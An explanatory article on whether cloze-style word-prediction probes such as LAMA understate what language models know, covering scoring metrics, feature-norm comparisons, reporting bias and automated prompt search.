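# Why word-prediction tests may understate what language models know

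## What word-prediction probes are and what they are taken to measure

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to words in a text. Developers train it on very large amounts of writing by having it predict words and then adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the actual words more probable. Much of that writing states facts, so a trained model can usually complete "Paris is the capital of ___" with "France". Researchers use such predictions, either in a gap or at the end of a text, to estimate how much factual knowledge a model has picked up. A test of this kind is called a word-prediction probe, and a sentence with a missing word for the model to fill in is called a cloze prompt.

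Such tests take little compute and are easy to score, but a wrong answer is ambiguous. If a model completes the sentence with "Belgium", its weights may lack the fact, or they may contain it in a form that this sentence did not bring out. Critics of word-prediction probes think the second case is common enough that the scores understate what models know. Judging that criticism requires knowing how a model arrives at a word and how the tests turn words into scores.

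### From a text to a probability

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For the position that it has to fill, the network computes a long list of numbers, the hidden state *h*, which depends on the surrounding text. A learned matrix *W* and a learned vector *b* turn the hidden state into one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then exponentiates each score and divides it by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to one:

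$$p(\text{token} \mid \text{context}) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

The answer probability is the probability that a model gives to a particular answer, which a researcher reads directly instead of from generated text. It estimates how likely the word is to appear at that point in a piece of writing. It reflects truth only indirectly, to the extent that people tend to write true sentences, and a word can also have a high probability because it is common.

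Language models differ in the context they use to predict a token. Left-to-right models, such as the GPT family, use only the tokens before it. They write by predicting the next token, adding it to the text and repeating, as nearly all of today's chat assistants do. Masked models, such as RoBERTa and BERT, the best known, use the text on both sides of a gap. In *BERT* (2018), Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google trained the model by picking 15% of the tokens in each text at random and having the network recover them. They replaced 80% of the picked tokens with a mask symbol and 10% with a random token, and left the other 10% unchanged.

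Given "Dante was born in ___ in the year 1265", a masked model can use the date to fill the gap, but a left-to-right model has to predict the missing word before it processes the date. *Knowledge-Aware Language Model Pretraining* (2020) explains that the standard benchmark therefore tests left-to-right models only on sentences where the gap comes at the end.

### The cloze test on human readers

Wilson Taylor, at the University of Illinois, introduced the gap-filling test in 1953, long before language models, to measure how readable a passage was. He named it "cloze" after "closure", the Gestalt psychologists' word for the tendency to complete a familiar pattern that has a piece missing. Haas (1960) describes the method in *An Inquiry into Possible Application of "Cloze-Procedure"*. The examiner deletes every nth word of a text (usually every fifth), replaces the deleted words with blanks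 of equal length, and gives a point for each word that the reader restores exactly. Synonyms get no points because Taylor had found no advantage in accepting them from ordinary readers.

Taylor did not at first intend the cloze procedure as a test of facts. Matuschak's notes on Taylor's "Cloze Procedure" (1953) quote a passage that distinguishes it from the ordinary sentence-completion test, in which an examiner chooses the deleted words to gauge knowledge of specific points. By that distinction, the "cloze" prompts researchers now give language models are sentence-completion items. Taylor later reported in *Recent Developments in the Use of "Cloze Procedure"* (1956) that cloze scores also track individual differences in comprehension, intelligence and knowledge.

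That breadth is a problem for anyone who wants to measure knowledge alone. To supply "cats" in "dogs bark and ___ meow", a reader must pay attention, know the words and grammar, connect meowing with cats, and have language habits that lead to the author's word. Failing at any of these can lose the point. Haas partly got round this by comparing scores before and after study, which a raw score alone doesn't allow. In that study, 15 adults with language impairments from brain damage filled 84 gaps, studied the passages, and then did clearly better on the same gaps. In *Do Cloze Tests Work?*, Brown (2002) looked back on more than twenty years of work with learners of English and judged the research inconclusive even about what cloze tests measure. One test had a reliability of 0.95 with one group of students and 0.31 with another.

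### How LAMA scores a fact

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) applied word-prediction probes to the factual knowledge of language models, using a benchmark named LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis). Databases such as Wikidata store facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, and LAMA converts most of its triples into fill-in-the-blank (cloze) prompts.

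1. Take a triple, for instance (Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, place of birth, Florence).
2. Find the template for the relation. The researchers wrote one by hand for each, here "[subject] was born in [object]".
3. Insert the subject and leave the object blank: "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in ___."
4. Have the model rank about 21,000 candidate tokens by their probability of filling the gap. These are the tokens that all the models under test have in common.
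5. Where the data list several correct objects for the same subject and relation, strike the others from the ranking.
6. Score 1 if the expected object comes first and 0 if it does not.

The average of these ones and zeros is called precision at one. The researchers computed it for each relation and then averaged the results across relations. The measure is strict. In the Conti example, BERT-large, the bigger of the two original BERT models, gave "Rome" and "Florence" about 17% each, but it scored zero because "Rome" ranked first by a margin too small to show in the rounded figures.

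The facts came from four collections. Google-RE contains places and dates of birth and places of death from Wikipedia, T-REx covers 41 Wikidata relations, ConceptNet supplies common-sense facts ("ravens can fly"), and SQuAD is a set of quiz-like questions, 305 of which the researchers rewrote as cloze prompts. BERT-large had the highest total on each. Its scores are now of historical interest, but researchers still compare later results with them.

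| Collection | Facts | Most-frequent-answer baseline (%) | BERT-large, precision at one (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE | 5,527 | 4.4 | 10.5 |
| T-REx | 34,039 | 22.0 | 32.3 |
| ConceptNet | 11,458 | 4.8 | 19.2 |
| SQuAD | 305 | none | 17.4 |

Recovering a third of the facts in T-REx was surprising in 2019, because a conventional system that extracted facts from sentences known to state them reached only 33.8, even with generous help in matching names. Scores also varied widely between relations. BERT-large scored 74.5 on T-REx relations with one object per subject and one subject per object, such as capitals, and 24.3 on many-to-many relations. It scored 1.4 on dates of birth.

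The baseline column shows what a system would score if it ignored the subject and always gave the most common object for the relation. On T-REx this baseline scores 22.0, about two-thirds of BERT-large's score, though it has the advantage of using counts from the test data.

This design is still in use. *MALAMUTE* (Shaier, Baker and colleagues, 2024) counts more than 80 datasets of cloze prompts, and *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) uses a descendant of LAMA to test recent left-to-right models as well as BERT and RoBERTa. This version writes out a full statement for each candidate answer ("Balach Marri died in Afghanistan", "Balach Marri died in Iran") and adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens. For masked models, it gets these log-probabilities by hiding the tokens one at a time. The statement with the highest total counts as the model's answer.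 Scoring whole statements allows answers of any length and gaps in any position. But it also turns the open gap into a multiple-choice question, with 6.5 options on average for most relations, so blind guesses are right more often.

### The lower-bound reading

Petroni and colleagues defined knowing a fact as predicting its object in a cloze prompt, a definition that others dispute. They treated the score as a lower bound on what a model knows, because using a different template for the same relation sometimes gave better results and sometimes worse. They compared the model to a database that stores a relation as "works-for" and would score zero if the user asked for "is-working-for". *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) gives the same reason for treating LAMA scores as lower bounds, and Shaier and colleagues also interpret them this way in 2024.

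Behind it lies an asymmetry between right and wrong answers. A model that puts the right token first out of 21,000 is unlikely to have done so by blind luck, so a success suggests that the fact is encoded, meaning that the weights store it in some recoverable form. A failure has several possible causes:

- **The fact is absent.** The model never met it in training, or training left no usable trace of it.
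- **The prompt is ambiguous.** For "The Sharon Cuneta Show was created in ___", BERT-large ranked "Manila" just above the expected "Philippines" and put "February" third; the sentence can ask for a city, a country or a month. *A Survey on Knowledge-Enhanced Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) gives the example of "Obama is a ___ by profession", where "Obama worked as a ___" may get a better answer.
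- **The model prefers another true word.** Birds have legs and eyes, as *Common Sense Beyond English* (2021) points out in criticism of LAMA's scoring. BERT-large completed "Birds have ___" with "wings" and lost the point, because the answer on file was "feathers". Striking out other correct answers helps only where the data list them.
- **The answer is longer than one token.** A single gap cannot hold it. LAMA omits such facts, which keeps them out of the failures but also leaves them unmeasured.
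- **The fact is encoded, but the model does not recall it.** Recall here means producing an encoded fact in answer to a question, and a prompt may lack the cues that would set it off.

Only the first of these five is ignorance, but precision at one scores them all as zero. Youssef, Koraş and colleagues (2023) accordingly warn in *Give Me the Facts!*, a survey of the field, that estimates of a model's knowledge can vary considerably with the input. Later researchers raised LAMA scores by changing only the prompts.

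People still take failure on a probe as evidence that a model lacks the knowledge being tested. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on anonymised text to keep them from memorising facts. On LAMA, one such model with three billion parameters scored 3.8%, against 40.3% for an ordinary counterpart, and the paper concludes that very little factual knowledge remains. Because both models took the same test, the comparison is much stronger evidence than a low score alone, but it does not show whether the model lacks the facts or has become worse at recalling them.

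Treating the score as a lower bound on what the model knows can fail in two ways. The test may miss knowledge that the model has, which leaves the bound true but possibly too low to be useful. It may also count a guess as knowledge, in which case the score may not be a lower bound. Safavi and Koutra (2021), in *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models*, note that probing assumes a better score means more knowledge, and they cite evidence that BERT can guess answers from superficial cues in the wording. Petroni and colleagues had already warned that BERT-large might have learned only which names tend to occur together. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) adds the problem of prompt bias, where the test sentence favours some answer whatever the subject.

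With a fixed number of options, a simple formula removes the effect of blind guessing. *CLADE* (2026) tested a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on which of five diseases a drug is linked to, using facts that the drug's Wikipedia article does not name. The model picked the right disease 25.1% of the time, where chance is 20%. If *k* is the share of facts that the model knows, *a* its accuracy and *c* the chance rate, then

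$$k = \frac{a - c}{1 - c} = \frac{0.251 - 0.200}{1 - 0.200} \approx 6.4\%$$

So the model got a quarter of the answers right, but on this estimate it knew only about one fact in sixteen. Even that may be too high, because the formula assumes that the model either knows the answer or guesses at random among all five. A model that could rule out one wrong disease each time and guessed among the other four would get 25% right without knowing any of the answers.

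In all of these tests, the researcher prompts the model with a text and looks at the model's words or their probabilities. A hidden-state classifier is a small separate program that researchers train to predict some property from the model's internal activations, such as whether two countries share a border. Much of the literature calls both methods "probing", but a hidden-state classifier can succeed where the model's own answer is wrong, and part of its success may come from what it learned in its own training.

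## Asking a model for the properties of things

One detailed argument for blaming the prompt for a wrong answer comes from *Probing Neural Language Models for Human Tacit Assumptions* (Weir, Poliak and Van Durme, 2020). The study tested two masked models, BERT and RoBERTa, each in a base and a large size, on everyday knowledge, such as that bears have fur and ladders are made of wood or metal. In 1978 the linguist Ellen Prince named such beliefs stereotypic tacit assumptions. They are beliefs about a kind of thing that speakers share and therefore leave unsaid, so someone who mentions a bear does not have to add that it has teeth and claws. These assumptions need not hold in every case; "countries have presidents" is one, although some countries have none.

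To find out what people assume, Weir and colleagues used feature norms, which are lists of properties that psychologists collect by asking many people to write down what a named thing is like. *The Centre for Speech, Language and the Brain (CSLB) concept property norms*, by Devereux, Tyler and colleagues (2013) at the University of Cambridge, supplied the lists. It covers 638 concrete things, each described by 30 people. A property's production frequency is the number of people who wrote it down. For "turtle", 23 of the 30 wrote that it has a shell, 18 that it swims and three that it has a beak.

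Weir and colleagues used these lists to give the models properties and have them name the thing, then to name the thing and have the models supply properties. The models did well at naming things, but their results with properties were much less consistent. The argument about prompts is an attempt to explain why.

### From properties to the thing

The researchers began with the property people had listed most often, as in "A ___ has fur", and added the next most frequent properties one at a time until the sentence had ten. They did this for 266 concepts, which gave 2,660 cloze prompts. They left out things whose names begin with a vowel sound because the article hints too strongly at the answer. For example, the models strongly favour "bee" in "A ___ buzzes" and "insect" in "An ___ buzzes". They also left out names missing from a shared vocabulary like LAMA's.

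RoBERTa-large's top three completions for "A ___ has fur" were "dog", "cat" and "fox", in that order. Adding that the thing is big and has claws moved "bear" up to second place, behind "cat". When the sentence listed eight properties, including that the thing is brown and lives in woods, "bear" came first.

The score for this direction is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR). If the right word comes first, the prompt scores 1; if it comes second, 1/2; if it comes tenth, 1/10. Over *n* prompts, the measure is

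$$\mathrm{MRR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\text{rank}_i}$$

This measure gives partial credit for a near miss, unlike precision at one. RoBERTa-large scored 0.23 with one property. With ten, the four models scored between 0.5 and 0.85, and RoBERTa-large scored highest. Most of the improvement came with the first four or five properties. RoBERTa-large scored higher with four properties than any of the other models did with ten.

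Weir and colleagues say that an MRR above 0.5 means that the top answer is right in most cases. The arithmetic does not guarantee this, because a model that always put the right word second would score exactly 0.5 without ever being right. If *p* is the share of prompts where the right word comes first, the remaining prompts can contribute at most 1/2 each, so

$$p \;\le\; \mathrm{MRR} \;\le\; p + \frac{1-p}{2}, \qquad\text{and hence}\qquad 2\,\mathrm{MRR}-1 \;\le\; p \;\le\; \mathrm{MRR}$$

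For RoBERTa-large at 0.85, this puts *p* between 70% and 85%, a strong result for a model with no training on the task. For a model at 0.5, *p* could be anywhere from 0% to 50%.

Most of the climb from 0.23 to 0.85 probably comes from the extra properties ruling out other animals, not from better cues bringing out hidden knowledge. A person would not guess "bear" from "has fur" alone either. Several of the remaining misses are reasonable answers. Ten properties of a buffalo, such as having horns, eating grass and living in herds, fit a cow equally well, and "cow" was RoBERTa-large's first choice. It also ranked "phone" above "telephone", which lost it half the credit. Other misses look like real errors. For something with rotors and blades, RoBERTa-large ranked "plane" well above "helicopter", while BERT-large got it right.

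### From the thing to its properties

To test the other direction, the researchers wrote prompts such as "Everyone knows that a bear has ___" and compared the words the models predicted with the properties people had listed. They used five sentence patterns, with 495 to 583 prompts for each, and kept only one-word properties.

Here a prompt has several right answers, so they used mean average precision (mAP). The calculation goes down the model's ranked list of words and stops at each right answer. There it takes the precision so far, *P(j)*, which is the share of the first *j* words that are right, and weights it by Δ*r(j)*, the fraction of all right answers that this one word represents. The sum is the average precision for the prompt, and mAP is its mean over all prompts:

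$$\mathrm{mAP} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j} P_i(j)\,\Delta r_i(j)$$

The table gives the results for the two large models, first with the whole vocabulary allowed and then with only the words people had used to complete the same pattern for anything in the norms.

| Pattern | BERT-large, all words | BERT-large, people's words only | RoBERTa-large, all words | RoBERTa-large, people's words only |
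|---|---|---|---|---|
| a hamster is ___ | .080 | .132 | .190 | .212 |
| a bucket is a ___ | .318 | .423 | .462 | .559 |
| a motorcycle has ___ | .043 | .138 | .317 | .367 |
| an anchor has a ___ | .260 | .307 | .263 | .329 |
| a sock is made of ___ | .328 | .339 | .503 | .533 |

These figures look poor beside an MRR of 0.85 partly because the two metrics measure different things. An MRR of 1 requires the model to rank only one right word first, while an mAP of 1 requires it to rank every listed property above every other word in the vocabulary. The prompts behind the high MRR also gave the model more information, since they contained ten properties, while those behind the mAP figures contained only the name of a thing and a verb.

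The bear example shows how much the scoring matters. The 30 people who described a bear wrote that it has fur (27 people), claws (15), teeth (11), cubs (7) and paws (7). RoBERTa-large's first five words were "teeth" (36%), "claws" (18%), "eyes" (5%), "ears" (3%) and "horns" (2%). Its top word, "teeth", is on the people's list, so a reciprocal rank based on the first right answer would be a perfect 1.

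If the five human answers are the complete answer key, "teeth" and "claws" contribute 1/5 each to the average precision and the other three rank sixth at best, so the score falls between 0.40 and 0.74. But bears also have eyes and ears, and if the key included them, the same ranking would score between 0.57 and 0.94. Of the model's top five answers, only "horns" is false. The absence of "fur", which nearly everyone had listed, is a more serious omission, but it shows only that RoBERTa-large gave that word a relatively low probability in that sentence.

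### Why a mismatch need not mean ignorance

Weir and colleagues discuss these difficulties under the heading "Limits to Elicitation". Elicitation means any procedure for getting a model to show knowledge that it has. Together with the failures they describe elsewhere in the paper, their argument runs as follows:

1. The people who wrote the norms knew that the task was to list properties. A masked model receives no such instruction, only the cues in the sentence.
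2. People list what is salient and what sets a thing apart, such as that a cow goes "moo". They leave out most of what they could confirm, such as that it has a heart or that a dog is larger than a pencil.
3. The grammar of the prompt allows words that are not properties at all. "A motorcycle has ___" can end in "wheels" but also in "arrived".
4. A model's words can therefore differ from people's lists even where the model has the same knowledge.

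The conclusion is only that the comparison with people may be unfair, which leaves open how much the models know. How much of the poor scores any unfairness can explain depends on how much each of the first three points matters in practice.

Weir and colleagues describe the participants as answering the question "What are the properties of X?", but Devereux and colleagues had given them more guidance. They read instructions, watched a short video of someone filling in the form, chose a relation from a menu (*is*, *has*, *does*, *made of* or free wording) and had to enter at least five properties for each thing.

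In place of all this, the models got the phrase "Everyone knows that". This is framing text, meaning words placed before the tested sentence that do not state the answer. When the researchers removed it, mAP averaged over the four models fell by .05 for "is" and .1 for "has", but rose by .06 for "is a" and .01 for "has a". RoBERTa-large lost nearly .3 on "has", almost its whole score for that pattern. That loss accounts for about three-quarters of the average drop on "has", so the other three models depended on the phrase far less.

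The RoBERTa-large result is good evidence that a low score can come from the prompt. The model's weights were the same with and without the three words, and these words contain no information about bears or motorcycles. Testing only the bare sentence would have suggested that the best of the four models knew almost nothing about what things have. But for two patterns the models did better without the phrase, and a researcher could not have known in advance which prompts it would improve. Later researchers searched systematically for better wording, and others put whole sentences of context before the blank.

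The framing text affected "has" and "has a" very differently. A likely reason is that "has a" must lead to a noun or an adjective, while "has" can also introduce an event rather than a property. BERT-large's top three predictions for "Everyone knows that a motorcycle has ___" were "crashed", "arrived" and "died".

The "people's words only" columns in the table above help measure this problem, because the restriction removes nearly all such words. BERT-large's score on "has" triples, from .043 to .138, while its score on "made of", which can be followed by hardly anything but a material, barely changes (.328 to .339). So grammar does lower scores where the argument implies it should, but BERT-large's score on "has" is still low with the problem removed. Even RoBERTa-large scores above .5 only on "is a" and "made of".

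Some answers fit the sentence and name a property but are false, and grammar doesn't explain these errors. RoBERTa-base's predictions for what a sock is made of were rubber, wood, metal, plastic and bones. Both BERT models gave wood as the material of nearly everything, and RoBERTa-base often predicted that a thing has legs, whatever the thing was. These answers look like defaults that a model produces when the name of the thing has too little influence on the prediction, and they would still be wrong under a longer answer key.

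The norms record the properties people thought to mention, so they leave out some true ones. Devereux and colleagues kept only properties that at least two people had produced. In their example, only one of the 30 people wrote that a turtle is cold-blooded, too few for the property to be kept. Models' rankings of the right answers also agree only weakly with how often people produced them. For RoBERTa-large, the rank correlation between probability and production frequency was between .11 and .39, depending on the pattern, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

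*AI‐Enhanced Semantic Feature Norms for 786 Concepts* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) points out that people themselves know far more than they list. Most people mention a long neck for giraffes and swans and little else. But when a researcher asks whether a duck, a beer bottle and a cello have long necks, most say yes. By the standard Weir and colleagues applied to the models, a person who wrote "has a long neck" under "cello" would probably have lost credit.

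Salience is the strongest part of the argument because it applies to any model, however good the prompt. The answer key lists only the properties people thought worth writing down. But salience can only explain why true answers were marked wrong, such as "eyes" and "ears" for a bear. It can't explain false answers such as "horns".

### Whether texts leave out the obvious

The models may instead lack some of this knowledge because their training texts seldom state it. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) uses the term "reporting bias" for the gap between how common something is in the world and how often people write about it.

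Their evidence came from counting how often things are mentioned in text. A program that extracted general claims from a large body of text produced 934,721 instances of the claim that a person may have eyes, and 1,568 of the claim that a person may have a spleen. In a collection of about a trillion words from the web, "murdered" appeared nearly four times as often as "breathed". To explain this, they draw on the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that speakers say as much as the listener needs and no more. People therefore have little reason to mention that a pencil is yellow or that a man has two legs, though they do mention a blue pencil or a man with one leg.

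Reporting bias could make a model fail a word-prediction probe in two ways. The model may never learn that bananas are yellow, or it may learn the fact and still give "yellow" a low probability because people rarely write that bananas are yellow.

A model can in principle learn facts that texts don't state, because texts imply many of them. In Gordon and Van Durme's examples, "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that a person has two legs, "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" shows that the writer expected it to break, and "The tree had no branches" would not be worth saying unless trees usually had them. How much a model can learn from such hints depends on the model, which may be why later and larger ones do better.

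Apidianaki and Garí Soler (2021), in *ALL Dolphins Are Intelligent and SOME Are Friendly*, use reporting bias to explain BERT's poor results with the properties of nouns. They took 509 nouns from an older set of norms, tried eleven templates and counted a success if BERT's top ten predictions included at least one adjective that the norms listed for the noun. BERT-large did best with "most balloons are ___", succeeding for 56.4% of nouns. Two of the singular templates, such as "a balloon is usually ___", did worse than a simple count of which words most often precede the noun in web text. They conclude that BERT has only marginal knowledge of such properties, at least as the norms record them. They add that some of BERT's answers were good even though the norms didn't list them. For mittens, the norms had "knitted" and "colourful", while BERT suggested colours and words like "thick" and "thin".

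They then moved the gap to the front of the sentence to test whether BERT could distinguish properties that all or most members of a kind have from those that only some have. Three English speakers had already labelled each pairing of noun and property with "no", "few", "some", "most" or "all". Their labels gave 788 pairings where the property is general, such as healthy bananas, and 808 where it is not, such as red apples. For each pairing, BERT had to fill the gap in a sentence like "___ bananas are healthy".

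If BERT had this knowledge in a form that the prompt could bring out, "all" should rank higher for bananas being healthy than for apples being red. BERT-large gave "all" a mean reciprocal rank (MRR) of .220 for general properties and .221 for the others. "Some" should rank lower for general properties, but its MRR was .201 for those and .166 for the others. In BERT-base, the three words ranked in the order of how common they are in English, with "all" first, "some" second and "most" third.

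This test has the same grammatical weakness as "a motorcycle has ___". BERT ranked "the" first for 86% of the general properties, with an average probability of 63%, and "The bananas are healthy" is good English about some particular bananas. That left little probability for the words that mattered. But grammar affects both groups of sentences alike, so it does not explain why "all" ranked no higher where it was true. The result is therefore evidence against BERT, though only for knowledge that this kind of sentence can bring out. When the researchers trained a classifier on BERT's hidden states to separate general from less general properties, it was right 66% of the time, against about 50% for guessing, so the hidden states probably contained some of this information, but not much.

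If reporting bias is the cause, models should do worst on visible properties, because these are the most obvious to everyone in a conversation. Weir and colleagues had found weak evidence of this, since visible properties helped their models identify a thing less than facts about its use or habitat did. But a typical visible property in the norms applies to about six things, and other properties to about three, so visible properties would be worse clues even without reporting bias.

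Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Visualizing the Obvious*, ran a better test, comparing language models with CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. For 109 things with a typical colour, they checked whether each model's first choice among eleven colours was correct. RoBERTa-large was right for 48.6% of the things. CLIP, which they gave ten pictures of each thing, was right for 84.4%. Choosing the colour word that most often precedes the noun in web text was right for 44.0%, the same as BERT-large. One would expect this match if the smaller language models were mostly reproducing what people write.

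GPT-3 scored 74.3% without any images to learn from, so its training text must have contained much of the colour information that RoBERTa-large and BERT-large had failed to show. Reporting bias therefore makes this information harder to learn from text, but not impossible. It is unclear how much of GPT-3's advantage came from greater knowledge and how much from a better prompt, because it was the only one of the language models to see a worked example before each question. An example shows a model what sort of answer the researcher wants, which Weir and colleagues said their prompts could not do. Even with an example, GPT-3 gave the same five properties, beginning with "tart", "acidic" and "sweet", for 20 different nouns, including "cap" and "cape" as well as fruit.

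### Once models could follow instructions

In 2020, Weir and colleagues wrote that nobody could ask an off-the-shelf language model directly about the properties of things. Today's models are trained to follow instructions, so researchers can give them the same property-listing task they give people, or ask about one property at a time.

Suresh and colleagues did the latter. They had people list properties for 786 things, then asked models whether a given property was true of a given thing, with "True" or "False" as the only answers. This removes all three of the difficulties in the 2020 argument. The model knows what the task is, it does not have to guess which properties people find worth mentioning, and "arrived" is no longer a possible answer. To check the models, the researchers used 6,122 pairings on which every human judge had agreed. They measured accuracy with d′, which compares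 how often a model accepts true pairings (*H*) with how often it accepts false ones (*F*):

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here *z* converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a normal curve, so a model that cannot tell true from false scores zero. One open model, Flan-T5 XXL, tended to answer "True", which produced many hits but also many false alarms. The best procedure, in which GPT-4o rechecked every "True" from a cheaper model, reached a d′ above 3.

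The researchers then used Flan-T5 XXL and GPT-4o to check about 6.4 million pairings of things and properties. The average number of properties per thing rose from about 20 on the human lists to about 700. Suresh and colleagues interpret this as evidence that people's knowledge is much richer than earlier norms suggested, but they acknowledge that some of the added properties may be false. The number of false additions may be large. If a procedure with a d′ of 3 made both kinds of error equally often, it would accept 93% of true pairings and 7% of false ones. Each thing was checked against some 8,200 properties, nearly all of them false, so 7% would be about 500 mistakes per thing. A stricter procedure would make fewer, but we can't tell from d′ alone how strict this one was. The accuracy check also left out the harder cases, which were the roughly 40% of pairings that the human judges saw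 and disagreed on.

A second experiment provides better support. Suresh and colleagues picked 1,424 comparisons on which the human lists and the enlarged lists gave opposite answers. For example, the human lists alone placed an accordion closer to a geyser than to a flute, while the enlarged lists placed it closer to a flute. When 31 students made the same comparisons, their judgments agreed with the enlarged lists 86.2% of the time. So the added properties carry a great deal of real information, even if 700 is too high. This also makes it hard to treat an ordinary feature norm as a complete answer key for a model.

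One drawback of yes-or-no questions is that the researcher supplies the property. Confirming that a cello has a long neck is easier than thinking of it. A model that always answers "True" will also get every true property right, so the false pairings matter as much as the true ones.

Models produced a different result when given the same task as people. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) gave 21 models the original instructions from two human listing studies, so this time the models were explicitly asked to list properties. It focused on abstract words such as "justice". It sorted every answer into four categories (physical experience, emotion and inner states, social content, and word associations) and correlated the models' mix of categories with people's, word by word. No model scored above .37 in either study, whereas two separate groups of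 people would correlate at .9 or more. The models gave too many word associations and too few emotions and inner states. Correlations were higher for concrete words, which are closer to the bears and ladders of 2020, but at .29 to .53 they were still far below the human level.

Missing instructions therefore cannot fully explain why models' lists differ from people's. But these correlations do not measure whether a model's answers are true. A model could list four true things about justice and score badly because people would have chosen others.

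To find out whether the models lacked the neglected kinds of knowledge, Chlapanis and colleagues also had them rate 751 nouns on 14 named dimensions, such as colour, taste, emotion and morality. The best model's ratings correlated with people's at .76. The paper gives the human ceiling as about .89 in its main text and .78 in an appendix, so the remaining gap is either modest or close to zero.

The two tasks can give very different results, as they did for Google's Gemma 3 models. From the 4-billion-parameter model to the 27-billion-parameter one, the correlation for ratings rose from .30 to .71. On the first listing study, it fell from .27 to .20, and the larger model ranked last of all 21. Comparing the two models only by their lists would have missed nearly all of the larger model's improvement.

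The ratings also bear on reporting bias. Llama 3.1, a family of models trained on text alone, scored −.16 on the sensory dimensions at 8 billion parameters and .73 at 70 billion. A large enough model can evidently learn a good deal about how things look, taste and feel from what people write. Movement was harder, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest models in the study, scored only .12 on it.

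Even with direct questions, a model's answers sometimes differ from people's because people's answers are inconsistent. *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* found that GPT-4's ratings of how strongly various colours go with a word matched human ratings well for "lion" and "peach" but badly for "bird" and "shoes". Birds and shoes come in many colours, and the study found that people's ratings are less consistent for words without a few dominant colours.

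## Rewording the prompt

Rewording a prompt can change a model's score a lot, as RoBERTa-large's dependence on "Everyone knows that" showed. Other researchers searched systematically for the wording that elicited the most facts. Between 2019 and 2021, they raised BERT-base's score on T-REx, the largest part of LAMA, from 31.1% to 48.6% without altering the model. But the searches used known answers to choose the wording, so some of the gain may not reflect knowledge that the handwritten prompts had missed.

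### Three ways to search for a prompt

In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (2019), Jiang, Xu and colleagues reasoned that a model may have learned a fact from sentences quite unlike the one in the test. A model that read "The birth place of Barack Obama is Honolulu, Hawaii" might do badly on "Barack Obama was born in ___". So they collected alternative wordings for each of the 41 relations in T-REx.

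1. Mine Wikipedia for sentences that contain both the subject and the object of a known fact, and keep the words between them. "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" gives "[subject] was born in [object]". For sentences like "The capital of France is Paris", where the important word comes before both names, use a grammatical parser to find the phrase that links them.
2. Paraphrase existing prompts by translating them into German and back, and keep the versions with the highest probability over the round trip.
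3. Score every prompt on a separate set of Wikidata facts, none of which is in the test.
4. Use the best prompt alone, or combine several.

To combine prompts, they gave each candidate answer *y* a score that adds up its log-probabilities under the different prompts *t*, with weights *w* that sum to one and that they fitted on the training facts:

$$s(y) = \sum_i w_i \log P(y \mid \text{subject}, t_i)$$

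The best single wording raised BERT-base's accuracy from 31.1% to 34.1%, and the best weighted combination of wordings raised it to 39.6%. For BERT-large, the best single wording raised accuracy from 32.3% to 39.4%, and the best combination raised it to 43.9%. Changing one word was sometimes enough for a large gain. Replacing "plays in ___ position" with "plays at ___ position" added 23.2 points on that relation, and replacing "was created in" with "was made in" added 10.8 on another. Weights fitted on BERT-large worked just as well on BERT-base (40.1%), so the gains were not specific to one model.

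Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, dropped the requirement that a prompt be readable English. Their prompts consist of the subject, five or seven "trigger" tokens and the gap. All the triggers start out as mask symbols, and a program replaces them one at a time. It relies on embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the input of the network. The gradient of the log-probability of the right answers shows how to change a trigger's embedding to make those answers more probable. The program looks for vocabulary tokens whose embeddings *e* point in that direction:

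$$\text{candidates} = \underset{w}{\text{top-}k}\left[\, e_w^{\top}\, \nabla \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) \right]$$

This is only an estimate, so the program tries each of the *k* candidates in the actual prompt, keeps the one that works best and repeats. The search used up to 1,000 facts per relation, with a fifth set aside for choosing the final prompt. For musical genres it produced prompts such as "Hall Overton fireplacemade antique son alto ___". BERT-base scored 43.3% with prompts like this.

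Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, then dropped the requirement that a prompt consist of tokens at all. An embedding in BERT-base is a point in a space of 768 dimensions, and the vocabulary occupies only scattered points in it. Their method, OptiPrompt, lets the vectors between subject and gap take any value in this space. It keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts the vectors by gradient descent, in order to minimise the average negative log-probability of the right object *o* for each subject *s* in the training facts *D*:

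$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(s,o)\in D} \log P(o \mid \text{prompt}(s))$$

The best version starts from the embeddings of the words in the handwritten prompt. It scored 48.6%, while AutoPrompt's published five-token prompts scored 42.2% on the same test.

### Prompts that favour the commonest answer

Using known facts to choose a prompt can reveal likely answers even if none of those facts is in the test, because the answers in T-REx are unevenly spread. Knowing that Dante was born in Florence doesn't tell you where John Donne was born, but "Antarctica" is the answer to 72% of the questions about continents, and "French" is the answer to 60% of those about native languages.

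Suppose a model is tested on which continent each of 100 places is in, and 72 are in Antarctica and seven are in each of four other continents. With prompt A, the model answers "Antarctica" every time and scores 72%. With prompt B, it gives the right answer for about half the places on each continent and scores 50%. A search for the most accurate prompt will select prompt A, even though the model's answers to it show no knowledge of any place.

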